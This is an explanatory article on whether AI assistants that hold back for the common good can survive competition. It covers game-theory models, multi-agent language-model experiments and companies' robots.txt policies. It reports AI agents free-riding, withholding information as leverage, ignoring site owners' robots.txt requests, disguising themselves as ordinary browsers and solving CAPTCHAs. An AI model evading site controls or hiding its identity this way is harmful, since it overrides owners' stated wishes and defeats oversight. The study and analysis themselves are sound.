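# Can an AI assistant that holds back for the common good survive competition?

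## What is collective restraint, and why could it cost a developer users?

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that does tasks for a person, such as answering questions, planning journeys, buying things and filling in forms. Several companies compete for users. Most of this help harms nobody, but in some settings the most effective help for one person would do damage if every assistant gave it to everyone.

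Suppose the quickest way into a town is along one main road. If a navigation assistant recommends that road to all its users, the road clogs, and drivers who don't use the assistant get stuck too. The assistant could instead send some of its users by a longer route. They would arrive a few minutes later than they might have, but traffic as a whole would move.

A booking assistant faces a similar choice when concert tickets go on sale. It could open fifty connections to the seller's site at once to improve its user's odds of getting two seats. If 100,000 fans had assistants that did this, the site would receive five million requests instead of 100,000 and might fail for everyone. An assistant that holds back sends one request and waits its turn.

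The third case is mass job applications, which recruiters already face. A job assistant can write and send 500 applications overnight, and paid services such as LazyApply sell something close to that. The average candidate sends 239% more applications than before ChatGPT's release in 2022, according to figures from the recruitment-software firm Greenhouse in Hindustan Times' *Job applicants are winning the AI arms race against recruiters*. Employers respond with software that filters applications out. Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, calls this cycle a "doom loop" in Royle (2026), *Greenhouse CEO says job seekers are paying $20 to apply*. Colliander (2026), in *AI-kapprustning på arbetsmarknaden*, a Swedish account of the same interview, reports 254 applicants per advert and a 412% rise in applications per recruiter. An assistant that holds back would send a few applications to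 jobs that suit its user.

In each case, the second kind of assistant shows collective restraint. It forgoes something that would help its own user because many assistants doing the same thing would harm everyone. An assistant is restrained in a given setting if it does this there, and unrestrained if it does whatever helps its user within the law. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) proposes, as a starting point for oversight, that agents take no action that would be illegal for their human user. Both kinds of assistant could meet that standard, since taking the main road and applying for 500 jobs are both legal.

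### How restraint differs from refusing a harmful request

Assistants already decline some requests, such as help with breaking into a neighbour's email account. A single act does the damage there, so an assistant can judge the request on its own. Collective restraint concerns acts that are harmless, or nearly so, when one person does them, but harmful when they add up. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of AI agents that share an energy reserve, attributes the failure to the cumulative effect of repeated withdrawals rather than to any single one.

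The boundary is not always clear. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes individually acceptable assistance, such as explaining a system's architecture or interpreting its logs, that removes a bottleneck and makes a harmful project feasible. Those pieces also add up, but within one person's plan, and an assistant that understood the plan could refuse to take part. The job seeker has no such plan, and the flood comes from thousands of people who each want a job.

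In ticket sales, a reseller whose software buys up hundreds of seats does harm alone, and a seller can fairly call that abuse. But a fan whose assistant sends fifty requests for one pair of seats does almost no harm until others do the same, so only the fan's case calls for collective restraint.

### Externalities and the prisoner's dilemma

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, unintentionally making it harder for colleagues to organise their own work.

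In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) used a game in which a trip takes 20 + 80 *n*/*N* minutes when *n* of *N* commuters choose the same road. With 50 commuters, each extra car adds 1.6 minutes to the trip of every driver on that road. Suppose, unlike in their game, that the alternative is a detour that always takes 75 minutes, and that 30 drivers are already on the main road. A thirty-first driver who joins them takes 69.6 minutes, 5.4 fewer than by the detour, but adds a total of 48 minutes to the other drivers' trips. An assistant that counts only its user's time would therefore choose the main road, while one that counts everyone's would choose the detour.

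To internalise a cost is to bear it, and so to take it into account. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) names the two usual remedies for externalities: liability, which makes whoever caused a harm pay for it afterwards, and regulation, which limits the action beforehand. Liability works only if someone can trace the harm to an actor, and the cases above fall far short of that, since no driver could say which car delayed them by 1.6 minutes. That leaves regulation or voluntary restraint.

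Voluntary restraint runs into the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model from game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. For example, Ana and Ben apply for the same jobs, each with an assistant that either sends a few well-aimed applications or floods every employer. The table gives invented figures for the interviews each wins in a month, with Ana's first.

| | Ben's assistant holds back | Ben's assistant floods |
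|---|---|---|
| Ana's assistant holds back | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| Ana's assistant floods | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

Ana gets more interviews if her assistant floods, whether Ben's holds back (8 against 6) or floods too (3 against 2). The same is true for Ben, so both assistants flood, and Ana and Ben get 3 interviews each instead of the 6 they would get if both held back. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so this outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

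When Ana's assistant holds back and Ben's floods, Ana can lose in two senses. Her relative loss is six interviews, because she wins six fewer than Ben, who uses a rival assistant. Her absolute loss is one interview, because she would have won one more if her own assistant had flooded too. A user may react to either loss.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of every assistant flooding a shared system. On a Friday evening in 2027, three competing reservation systems in San Francisco make phantom bookings to secure seats for their users. The restaurants overbook in response, prices surge, and tables sit empty at fully booked restaurants. Each system still meets its objective perfectly. The example shows why making assistants better at serving individual users does not solve the problem.

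People can sometimes overcome the dilemma. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) traces how the theory developed. The economist Mancur Olson argued that the larger a group is, the more its members are tempted to free-ride, or enjoy a common benefit without contributing. Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments then showed that when the same players meet repeatedly, cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move can beat constant defection. Elinor Ostrom found real communities in which communication and repeated dealings sustained cooperation. Fans at a ticket sale have none of these advantages because there are many of them, they don't know one another, and they may never compete again.

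Not every collective harm is a prisoner's dilemma. In the main experiment of Ezaki and colleagues, 50 AI agents chose between two identical roads each day. When a daily message named the less crowded road, trips averaged 64 minutes. When the message added that many other drivers might also switch to that road, about 96% of the agents took the other one and trips averaged 95 minutes. Any agent on the busy road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, so self-interest and the common good both favored switching. The remedy in this case is an assistant that reasons better about crowds, which requires no sacrifice from anyone.

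### Whom should an assistant serve?

People disagree about whether an assistant should make a sacrifice when one is needed. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, want assistants that represent their users and act exclusively in their interests, somewhat as a lawyer does. They worry that if large platform companies control the assistants through which people shop, read and work, those companies can steer their users, and that the techniques that make a model well behaved can also limit what its users are free to do. On this view, a developer has no right to decide what its users should give up for others.

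Kapoor and colleagues concede that agent advocates do nothing to solve collective action problems such as the prisoner's dilemma, but add that advocates need not make them worse. They would give part of that job to independent bodies called digital clearinghouses. Agents' transactions would pass through these clearinghouses, which would watch for harm to third parties while the advocates stayed loyal to their users.

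Gabriel and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, gave an early statement of the other view. They treat alignment, the fit between an AI system's conduct and the right goals, as a relation among four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours the user at society's expense, for instance by creating negative externalities, or society at the user's expense, by unduly limiting the user's freedom for a collective goal. They leave what counts as disproportionate to principles that a fair public process would have to settle.

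Both positions recognise the harm and leave room for outside rules, but they disagree about what an assistant should do where no rule exists. Gabriel and colleagues doubt that laws can settle every such case, and their examples range from national energy policy to watching a neighbourhood fireworks show from the street without a ticket. An assistant that acted purely as its user's advocate would always choose the free view. One that also owed something to others would sometimes buy a ticket, and its user might reasonably question its right to spend their money.

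How much an assistant should hold back is a moral and political question. Whether a developer can sustain that restraint when its rivals have not adopted it is a separate question, and the answer matters to both positions. If restraint drives users to rivals, the second view may be correct and still have no effect on the assistants people use.

### Two choices, made by different people

Ana and Ben chose how their assistants would behave. In practice, users choose an assistant, and the developer chooses how it behaves for all its users.

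Users face the dilemma shown in the table. Someone who picks a restrained assistant bears all the disadvantages of its restraint but gets only a tiny share of the benefit, which is spread among everyone on the road or in the queue.

Developers face a second dilemma. Each might prefer a world in which ticket sites work and recruiters read what applicants send. But if one developer practises unilateral restraint, holding back while its rivals do not, the rivals can offer its users a better deal. Gabriel and colleagues recognised this problem in the easier case where a law already exists, and wanted the law to carry penalties so that no provider could gain by "defecting" on its users' behalf.

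Ordinary product development can also erode restraint. According to *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026), commercial training aims to satisfy each user and rarely treats collective outcomes as a primary objective. A company that trains its assistant on user ratings could therefore gradually remove a restraint without any manager deciding to drop it. A developer can also abandon restraint because it expects to lose users, before any have left. However, developers are few and compete in the same market year after year, so by Olson and Axelrod's reasoning they are more likely to cooperate with one another than their users are.

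### Four links from restraint to lost users

A developer loses users through restraint only if four things hold. The restraint must leave the user worse off in some way, the user must notice, the user must be able to switch, and a less restrained rival must be available. Whether each condition holds is an empirical question. Because all four must hold for the same user, the total loss can be small even when each condition is fairly common. If restraint left 30% of users worse off, a third of those noticed, and half of those who noticed had both a rival to go to and the means to switch, the developer would lose 5% of its users. These figures are also invented, and in some markets a 5% loss would be alarming.

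Of the steps in the argument, people most readily take for granted that restraint leaves the user worse off. Colliander reports that applicants who flag a single "dream job" each month are hired about five times as often as others. Keen or well-qualified people may be more likely to use the flag, so it may not explain the whole difference. Still, the figure doesn't support the idea that 500 applications beat one good one. A gap between two groups of users is also poor evidence that restraint caused it. When Ezaki and colleagues put 15 AI agents and 5 people on the same two roads, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44, even though none of the agents was holding back for others.

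Users may find it hard to notice when an assistant's restraint leaves them worse off. A driver sees how long the trip took but not how long the other road would have taken. A fan who fails to get tickets sees that most other fans failed too. Few users will ever check whether their assistant honours robots.txt, the public file a website uses to ask automated visitors to stay away. But a job seeker whose assistant sends 12 applications while a friend's sends 500 will notice at once, even if the 12 do better, so a developer can lose users over restraint that did those users no harm.

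Kapoor and colleagues expect that leaving an all-purpose assistant will be harder than leaving a website, because a new assistant will lack the information about the user that the old one has built up over years. They point to OpenAI's decision to let ChatGPT draw on all of a person's past conversations. This gives a restrained developer only limited protection, since users can switch assistants for some tasks and not others. A job seeker can keep the usual one for email and recipes and pay a specialist service to send applications for a month.

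An assistant that limits job applications already has unrestrained rivals. Royle reports that people pay $20 to have a service apply for every job on Greenhouse's platform. But employers can limit what such a service achieves. OpenAI accepts no more than five applications from one person in six months, whether or not they use such a service. The Markup, a technology publication, received more than 400 applications within 12 hours of advertising an engineering post, many of them apparently fake, according to Futurism's *If You're a Real Person Looking for a Job* (2026). After a day it took the advert off the job boards and looked for candidates by word of mouth, which closed the boards' route to every applicant, including those who had sent one careful letter.

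## How much do users of a restrained assistant lose in a mixed population?

In a mixed population, restrained and unrestrained assistants compete for the same thing, as they now do in a recruiter's inbox. How much the restrained assistant's users lose depends heavily on what they are competing for. Their loss in a lottery for restaurant tables, for example, is very different from their loss in a choice between two roads.

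### A lottery for ten tables

Suppose a restaurant has 10 tables for one evening and 1,000 people want a table. Each person's assistant submits entries, and the restaurant draws 10 at random. A restrained assistant enters its user once, while an unrestrained assistant enters its user 10 times, which the rules allow.

If every assistant is restrained, the restaurant receives 1,000 entries and each person has a 1% chance. If 100 of the 1,000 people instead have unrestrained assistants that send ten entries each, the total rises to 1,900. A person with a restrained assistant then has a chance of 10 in 1,900, or about 0.5%, while a person with an unrestrained one has about 5.3%, ignoring the small chance that someone wins twice.

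| Users with unrestrained assistants | Entries | Restrained user's chance | Unrestrained user's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1% | – |
| 10% | 1,900 | 0.5% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 5,500 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| All | 10,000 | – | 1% |

Once everybody enters ten times, each person is back at 1% and the website carries ten times the load.

When 10% of users have unrestrained assistants, a restrained user's relative loss against them is 4.7 percentage points. Her absolute loss is nearly the same, because one person's extra entries hardly change the draw in a large crowd. If her own assistant had also entered ten times, the restaurant would have drawn from 1,909 entries instead of 1,900, and her chance would have been 5.2%.

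A user of the restrained assistant may not notice her disadvantage after one evening, since about 95% of people with unrestrained assistants don't get a table either. But if the restaurant held the same lottery every month, about 6% of people with restrained assistants would win at least once in a year, compared with 48% of those with unrestrained ones, and friends who compared results would see the difference.

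### Two roads into town

Suppose a town has a fast road and a slow road. The fast road takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it, and the slow road always takes 60 minutes. If everyone takes the fast road, the trip takes 60 minutes, and no driver can save time by moving to the slow one.

A developer whose navigation assistant serves 20% of drivers decides to send half of its users, 10% of all drivers, on the slow road. The fast road then carries 90% of drivers and takes 54 minutes. Half of the developer's users need 60 minutes and half need 54, so they average 57 minutes, while everyone else needs 54.

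The developer's users take 3 minutes longer on average than users of rival assistants. But they are 3 minutes faster than if their assistant had left them all on the fast road, and even the diverted drivers take no longer than the 60 minutes they took before. The app would still come last in a comparison of navigation apps by average travel time.

A diverted driver could object that she would have arrived 6 minutes sooner, in about 54 minutes, if she alone had ignored the advice. She has lost nothing, though, when judged by the policy that her assistant applies to all its users. The developer sets that policy, but she decides whether to follow it and which app to use next time.

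In the lottery, users of the restrained assistant lose even when the comparison covers the whole policy. If the assistants of all 900 restrained users entered ten times each, every one of those users would have a 1% chance of a table instead of 0.5%. A driver who stays off the fast road makes it faster for everyone on it, including other users of the same assistant. But the lottery always has ten tables, so every table that restrained users forgo goes to someone else.

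### Leakage

Leakage is the part of a restrained user's sacrifice that goes to unrestrained rivals instead of benefiting the common resource. Suppose all 1,000 people in the lottery have unrestrained assistants, and 500 of them switch to a restrained one. Together, those 500 could expect to win 5 tables before the switch and 0.9 after it. The other 4.1 tables go to the 500 who did not switch.

The website's load falls from 10,000 entries to 5,500 as long as the rivals carry on as before. If they respond to the quieter website by entering 19 times each, the load returns to 10,000 and the restrained users have given up their tables without reducing it.

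Leakage can be complete on roads too. Suppose the fast road instead takes 75 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it. Drivers who care only about their own time fill it until it takes 60 minutes, with 80% of drivers on it and 20% on the slow road. If a developer moves 10% of all drivers to the slow road, the fast road briefly takes 52.5 minutes. Other drivers then switch from the slow road until the fast road takes 60 minutes again. Every trip takes 60 minutes, as it did before, so restraint brings no lasting benefit but leaves no driver worse off. The earlier example had no leakage because every selfish driver was already on the fast road.

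Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, found the same effect in a mathematical model where self-driving cars that minimise everyone's total travel time share roads with human drivers who minimise their own. In one network of six roads, total travel time stayed the same over certain ranges as the share of self-driving cars rose. Within those ranges, the number of vehicles on each road stayed the same, and only the mix of self-driving and human-driven ones could change.

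In an experiment with recent AI models, the effect of one agent's restraint depended on whether rivals could take what it left. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) put five models from different developers, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, into two simulated worlds where agents earn points by eating apples. In one world, apples grow only if somebody spends time cleaning a shared river. One cooperative agent kept the apples growing for the whole group, but this lowered its own score. The other world is an orchard where picked apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. One cooperative agent could not save the orchard, because other agents could eat any apple it left. The experiment was small, with three versions of each world, but its results match the lottery, where the lighter load on the website is like the clean river and the tables are like the orchard's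 apples.

### Why the gap can shrink or grow

As unrestrained assistants spread, the gap between the two groups of users can widen or narrow, depending on the setting. In the lottery, if *u* is the share of users with unrestrained assistants, a restrained user's chance of winning is 1% / (1 + 9*u*) and an unrestrained user's is ten times that. The gap is therefore 9% / (1 + 9*u*), which shrinks from about 9 percentage points when almost everyone has a restrained assistant to about 0.9 when almost nobody does. It shrinks only because extra entries add less to the chances of the users who send them. The restrained user's own chance also falls, from 1% to 0.1%.

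On the two roads, a diverted driver's trip takes longer than a fast-road driver's by 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers diverted. This gap also shrinks as restraint becomes rarer, and is zero when nobody holds back.

A ticket site that can't keep up with demand is different, because users of restrained assistants lose more as unrestrained ones become common. Suppose 1,000 fans try to load a page in the first minute of a sale, and the site can answer 2,000 requests in that minute, chosen at random if more arrive. As in the earlier ticket example, a restrained assistant sends one request and an unrestrained one sends fifty. If 1% of fans have unrestrained assistants, the site receives 1,490 requests and answers them all, so restrained fans lose nothing. At 10%, it receives 5,900 requests, and a restrained fan has a 34% chance of getting through, while an unrestrained fan is almost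 certain to. At 50%, the chances are 8% and 98%. A developer that measured the loss while unrestrained assistants were rare would find none, but that result could be badly wrong a year later.

Game theorists call these two pressures "greed" and "fear". Guo and colleagues use the standard definitions, in which greed is present if defectors earn more than cooperators when many others cooperate, and fear is present if defectors earn more when few others cooperate. The lottery has both, though greed is much larger. The ticket site has only fear, because it works well until too many assistants flood it. Designers of internet software faced a related problem when programs that slow down on a crowded line had to share it with programs that do not.

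### Experiments with mixed groups of models

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested how cooperative and uncooperative models fare together in a public goods game. Four players each start a round with 100 points and either keep them or put them into a common pot. The pot doubles, and the four players share it equally. Each contribution of 100 points therefore returns 50 points to every player, including the contributor.

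If all four contribute, each finishes the round with 200 points. If one keeps its points, it finishes with 250 and the other three with 150. In this game, a contributor always finishes 100 points behind a free-rider in its group and 50 points below what it would have had by keeping its own points, however many others contribute.

The experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers directly, and o1, which first works through a problem in steps. In single rounds, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials and o1 in 20. Li and Shirado then formed groups of four in all five possible mixes, from all GPT-4o to all o1. Each mix played 100 games of ten rounds, and every agent could see what the others had done in earlier rounds.

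In mixed groups, o1 tended to earn more than GPT-4o, at least in the early rounds. With two agents of each kind, GPT-4o contributed about 95% of the time at first and o1 about 20%, which would give each GPT-4o agent roughly 120 points in the opening round and each o1 agent roughly 195. The two models' behaviour then converged, mostly because GPT-4o contributed less after playing alongside o1, although o1 also contributed somewhat more. Cooperation in these groups fell from 57.5% at the start to below 50%.

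News reports of the study featured a much larger number. SciTechDaily's *AI Is Learning to Be Selfish, Study Warns* (2025), a text from Carnegie Mellon University, quotes Li as saying that the selfish behaviour dragged down cooperative models "by 81% in collective performance". The figure matches a comparison between two kinds of unmixed group. Four copies of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average over the ten rounds and four copies of o1 earned 740, which is 81% less. The 81% therefore measures how much less a group earns when none of its members is a cooperative model than when all of them are, not how much a cooperative model loses to selfish rivals.

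Even that comparison depends on which points are counted. The totals are consistent only with counting the points that contributions create, which can't exceed 4,000 in ten rounds. If they also included the 4,000 points players receive at the start of the rounds, they would be 7,932 and 4,740, a fall of 40%.

Step-by-step reasoning only partly explains how much a model cooperates. In all five model families that Li and Shirado compared, the reasoning version cooperated less in the public goods game, and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also found reasoning models free-riding in such games. But Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in 93 of 100 trials with its reasoning mode on, while DeepSeek-V3, which has no reasoning mode, contributed in only 23. Which company made the model seems to matter at least as much as whether it reasons. *Large language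 models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 38 games.

### When cooperating is also the selfish choice

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, in a game that is more like the road than the lottery. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool ends below 120 units, there is a known risk that a catastrophe wipes out everything the players have kept.

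Within any group, a player who pays less expects to finish ahead of one who pays more, unless disaster is certain. Suppose the risk is 90%, everyone else pays 20 units, and one player pays nothing. The pool ends at 100, short of the target. The free-rider has a 10% chance of keeping its 40 units, so it expects 4 on average. The others have 20 units left each and expect 2. The free-rider does twice as well as the others, but it would have kept 20 units for certain by paying its share.

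When a group in this game contributes only what it needs, a cooperative player depends on every other player. In 1,500 games that put two different models in one group, a single agent that stopped contributing in the last round often made the group fail if the other members had each contributed exactly their share. Groups that had contributed more than they needed could absorb the shortfall. Users of a restrained assistant can therefore lose both their contribution and what it was meant to protect.

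How far one agent can exploit another also depends on the rules of the game. *When Agents Lie* (2026) studies AI agents that make public announcements before they act. In one of its games, diners share a restaurant bill, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. A single Llama model among four GPT models earned 0.82 on average, while the others averaged 2.37. The Llama model also earned less than the 2.00 that each diner gets when everybody orders the expensive dish. The paper attributes the gap to the models' incompatible readings of one another's announcements, so it may be due more to misunderstanding than to generosity. The gaps reached only 0.45 in the public goods game and were smaller still in three other games.

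An agent doesn't always benefit from being uncooperative. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten agents tasks that each required information held by the others. Agents lost nothing by sharing, and all were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. Across eight models, performance ranged from 6% to 79% of the possible maximum. OpenAI's o3 reached 17%, while the smaller o3-mini reached 50%.

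Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from inability. When software answered every request for information, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, but it reached 15% when software made the requests and o3 had to answer them. In its notes before acting, o3 often described information as a bargaining chip. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each shared item nearly tripled its output.

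All ten agents in a run were copies of one model, so the experiment can't show how much a cooperative model would lose among uncooperative ones. It does show that a model can hold back help and gain nothing by it. The lottery's unrestrained assistant is cleverly selfish, but some real rivals will be merely unhelpful, which makes the gap smaller.

Restraint can also go too far. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) simulated agents that live off a shared resource. Altruistic populations did best in harsh environments, while mixed populations had better group outcomes in rich ones. Some altruistic agents built on language models harvested so little that they starved, without helping anyone else. An assistant makes the same mistake if it sends its user down the slow road when the fast one is half empty.

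### Roads shared by altruistic and selfish cars

Traffic researchers have studied mixed populations for longer than AI researchers have. Yi and Wei's altruistic cars choose a route by adding the delay they cause others to their own travel time. In the earlier example, when a share *x* of drivers take the fast road, each spends 60*x* minutes on it and adds a total of 60*x* minutes to everyone else's trips. An altruistic car therefore counts the fast road as 120*x* minutes and takes the slow road whenever more than half of all drivers are on the fast one.

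If every car did this, half would take each road and the average trip would last 45 minutes instead of 60. If only 20% did, those cars would all take the slow road and need 60 minutes, while everyone else would need 48. The average would be 50.4 minutes. The altruistic drivers would lose nothing compared with the original 60 minutes, but the 12-minute gap would be easy to see.

The altruistic cars' sacrifice usually helps in these models, but not always. *Altruistic Autonomy* (2018) developed an algorithm for routing altruistic self-driving cars on parallel roads and tested it in a traffic simulator. Yi and Wei cite it as showing that even a little altruism can cut total travel time considerably. Yi and Wei also prove that altruistic cars never increase total travel time on parallel roads, or on sets of parallel roads joined end to end.

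In more complicated road networks, a small share of altruistic cars can increase total travel time. Yi and Wei altered the travel time of one long direct road in a six-road network with a link between two of the routes. Total travel time then rose as the share of altruistic cars grew from zero to about 5%. The first few altruistic cars took the long road to reduce total travel time, but they lost more time there than they saved the others. In such a network, a developer with a small share of drivers could make its own users slower and the town's traffic worse.

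Giving way in traffic is a smaller version of the same choice. *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (2021) simulated motorway cars that could open a gap for a merging vehicle. Cars trained to weigh others' interests gave up some of their own progress to open the gap, and their simulation had fewer crashes and better traffic flow than one with purely selfish cars. These road results come from equations and simulators, so they don't account for drivers who get annoyed and turn the feature off.

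### From games to products

The payoff calculations in these games apply to real products better than the behaviour seen in them does. The lottery's tenfold gap requires only a fixed number of places and a rule that rewards repeated attempts. Concert tickets, restaurant tables and scarce appointments can all meet those conditions, and when they do, users of a restrained assistant should expect a real loss. Where restraint improves something its own users share, such as the roads, they may lose only relative to users of other assistants.

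How often a model cooperates in a game is weak evidence of how a product will behave, because the instructions have a large effect. Four of the five models that Huynh and colleagues tested kept paying into the pool when the risk of catastrophe was zero and payment could only cost them money. When the instructions added that only the player's own payoff mattered, most of them paid less. A commercial assistant works for a particular user, so its situation is closer to the one in the second set of instructions. In other studies, the instructions include the restraint. *Sharing the Road* (2026), in which language models bargain over road space, includes a setting where one side's prompt describes self-driving cars as valuing fairness and the other's describes human-driven cars as aggressive.

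*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) provides some evidence that behaviour in games predicts behaviour at work. But a scientific team shares a goal, so the result may not apply to two assistants trying to book the same restaurant table.

The players in these games also know more about one another than users do. In a group of four, GPT-4o contributed less after seeing o1 keep its points. A fan's assistant can't see how many requests 100,000 others sent, and it follows its developer's rule until the developer changes it. The games leave out customers, who might never notice a 3-minute gap, and the restaurant owner, who could remove the tenfold advantage by accepting one entry per person.

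## What do AI assistants hold back from today?

Today's assistants differ most clearly in how they treat websites whose owners ask AI programs to stay away. Suppose someone asks an assistant what a newspaper reported this morning, and the newspaper has publicly asked AI programs not to open its pages. Anthropic's published rules keep Claude from opening the page, but OpenAI's ChatGPT may open it.

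The newspaper loses almost nothing when an assistant fetches one article this way. If most readers got their news like this, the paper would lose the visits that sell its advertising and subscriptions, and assistants would eventually have less news to fetch. An assistant that does not fetch the article is therefore showing collective restraint, and its user gets a worse answer, or none, as a result.

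### How a website asks machines to keep out

The newspaper makes this request in its robots.txt file. According to Calvano (2025) in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, the practice dates to 1994 and the file sits at the root of a site, for example at example.com/robots.txt. The site's owner names a program and then lists the pages it should avoid. With the two lines `User-agent: Claude-User` and `Disallow: /`, the owner asks Anthropic's page-opening program to stay off the whole site.

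A program that honours the file downloads it first, looks for its own name and skips any page the rules cover. A program that ignores the file requests the page and usually gets it. Keeping it out takes separate software that refuses its requests.

AI companies run several such programs. A training crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Anthropic's ClaudeBot, collects pages in bulk to build future models. A search crawler, such as OAI-SearchBot or Claude-SearchBot, indexes pages so that an assistant can find them later. A user-triggered fetcher, such as ChatGPT-User or Claude-User, opens a page in response to a user's request. Both companies tell site owners that they can use robots.txt to turn away the training and search crawlers, but they disagree about whether this also applies to the fetcher.

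### What each company promises

Anthropic promises that all three of its programs will honour the file. An owner who disallows Claude-User stops Claude from retrieving the site's pages to answer a user's question, and Anthropic warns that this may make the site less visible to people who search through Claude. It also promises not to bypass CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to tell people from machines, and to be careful about how fast it crawls any one site. Limiting the speed is the same kind of restraint as sending a ticket seller one request instead of fifty, though Anthropic's promise covers reading pages, not booking seats.

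OpenAI takes the other position on ChatGPT-User: "Because these actions are initiated by a user, robots.txt rules may not apply." Before OpenAI changed the wording, its documentation listed ChatGPT-User among the programs that robots.txt governed, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. PPC Land (2026) dates that change to 9 December 2025 and Google's similar rule for its fetcher, Google-Agent, to 20 March 2026.

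Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and a browser called Comet, says its fetcher generally ignores robots.txt because a person has requested the page, according to Search Engine Journal. The SPUR Coalition, a group of news publishers, is drawing up common standards for AI companies' use of their work. It found that Meta's and Amazon's developer documentation also allows their assistants to bypass robots.txt when a person has made the request, Press Gazette reports.

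| Company | User-triggered fetcher | Stated rule on robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Honours it |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | It may not apply |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Generally ignores it |
| Google | Google-Agent | Generally ignores it |
| Meta | meta-externalfetcher | May bypass it, according to SPUR |
| Amazon | Amzn-User | May bypass it, according to SPUR |

The page that sets out Anthropic's promise covers only the three named programs. It refers site owners elsewhere for Claude-Agent, the name for browsers that Anthropic hosts and Claude operates to complete tasks for users. The promise for Claude-User therefore may not apply when Claude operates a browser, and assistants increasingly work that way.

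### Does it matter that a person asked?

OpenAI's reason depends on treating an assistant much like a web browser. When a person clicks a link, Chrome opens the page without checking robots.txt, and people don't expect it to. On this view, asking ChatGPT to read the page is the same act with a different tool. OpenAI adds that ChatGPT-User does not crawl the web automatically. The argument fits the position of Kapoor and colleagues, who want assistants to act only for their users. An advocate of that position might ask why a newspaper should be able to turn away its readers' assistants when it can't choose their browsers.

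Publishers reply that a reader who opens the page in a browser sees the adverts and the invitation to subscribe, while a reader who gets a summary may never visit the site. TollBit, a company that monitors AI traffic for publishers, calculated in its report on the second quarter of 2025 that AI applications fetched about 135 pages in real time for every visitor they sent to a publisher. By the fourth quarter, the click-through rate from AI tools had fallen from 0.8% to 0.27%, according to TollBit figures in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*.

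Those figures show that few people click. The publishers' loss depends on how many would have gone to the newspaper if the assistant hadn't answered, which the figures don't measure. Someone who asks an assistant to settle a bet about a football score, for example, might otherwise have asked a friend.

The phrase "a person asked" also covers standing requests. Press Gazette mentions personalised news digests among the tasks that the new assistants perform. A user can request a digest once and receive it every morning for a year. Although a person asked, a program that visits the same twenty news sites at six o'clock each day behaves much like a crawler.

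Companies may see this differently when the website is their own. Press Gazette reports that Amazon sued Perplexity because Comet's agent was visiting Amazon's shop without permission, and that Amazon lost. Perplexity's users had presumably asked for those visits too.

The harm can add up no matter who started each visit, just as a main road can clog when every driver on it asked for the quickest way into town. The companies' reason doesn't show that opening the page is harmless, but it might still justify opening it if an assistant's duty to get its user the page outweighs its duty to send the newspaper a visitor.

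### The publishers' letter

SPUR has written to Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Perplexity about these rules, Press Gazette reports. The coalition's board includes the BBC, the Guardian's parent company, Sky News, the Telegraph and the Associated Press. In the week before it wrote, Meta launched a personal assistant named Muse and OpenAI launched one named Dots.

The letter asks each company whether it will respect publishers' controls on machine use and when it would make any changes. It also asks any company that plans to keep opening pages against a publisher's wishes to explain why. SPUR added that it would seek to protect its members' rights if necessary. Anthropic was not among the recipients, and Press Gazette contrasts Anthropic's rule with theirs.

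SPUR's formal position allows no exception for requests that come from a user. SPUR says every machine-enabled use of content, including summarising and translating, must respect the controls that publishers set through robots.txt or other tools. It also asks AI companies not to get around a block by obtaining the page through a third party, and to make their programs identify themselves and their operators.

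A robots.txt rule for a particular program works only if the program identifies itself. David Buttle, a co-founder of SPUR, wrote that Meta routes much of Muse's traffic through a headless browser (a web browser run by software with no person at the screen), so publishers can't tell whether a visit comes from the assistant or from a person. TollBit described a similar problem in 2025 with Comet, which appears to load pages from the user's own computer and identifies itself to websites as Chrome. TollBit also found that the newest AI browsers, and some tools that developers use to collect pages, could solve CAPTCHAs.

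If an assistant looks like a person, neither the site owner nor a researcher can tell whether the assistant's developer is keeping a promise. Only the developer knows, so if it were losing users by keeping the promise, it could break the promise without anyone else noticing.

### How often do AI programs ignore the file?

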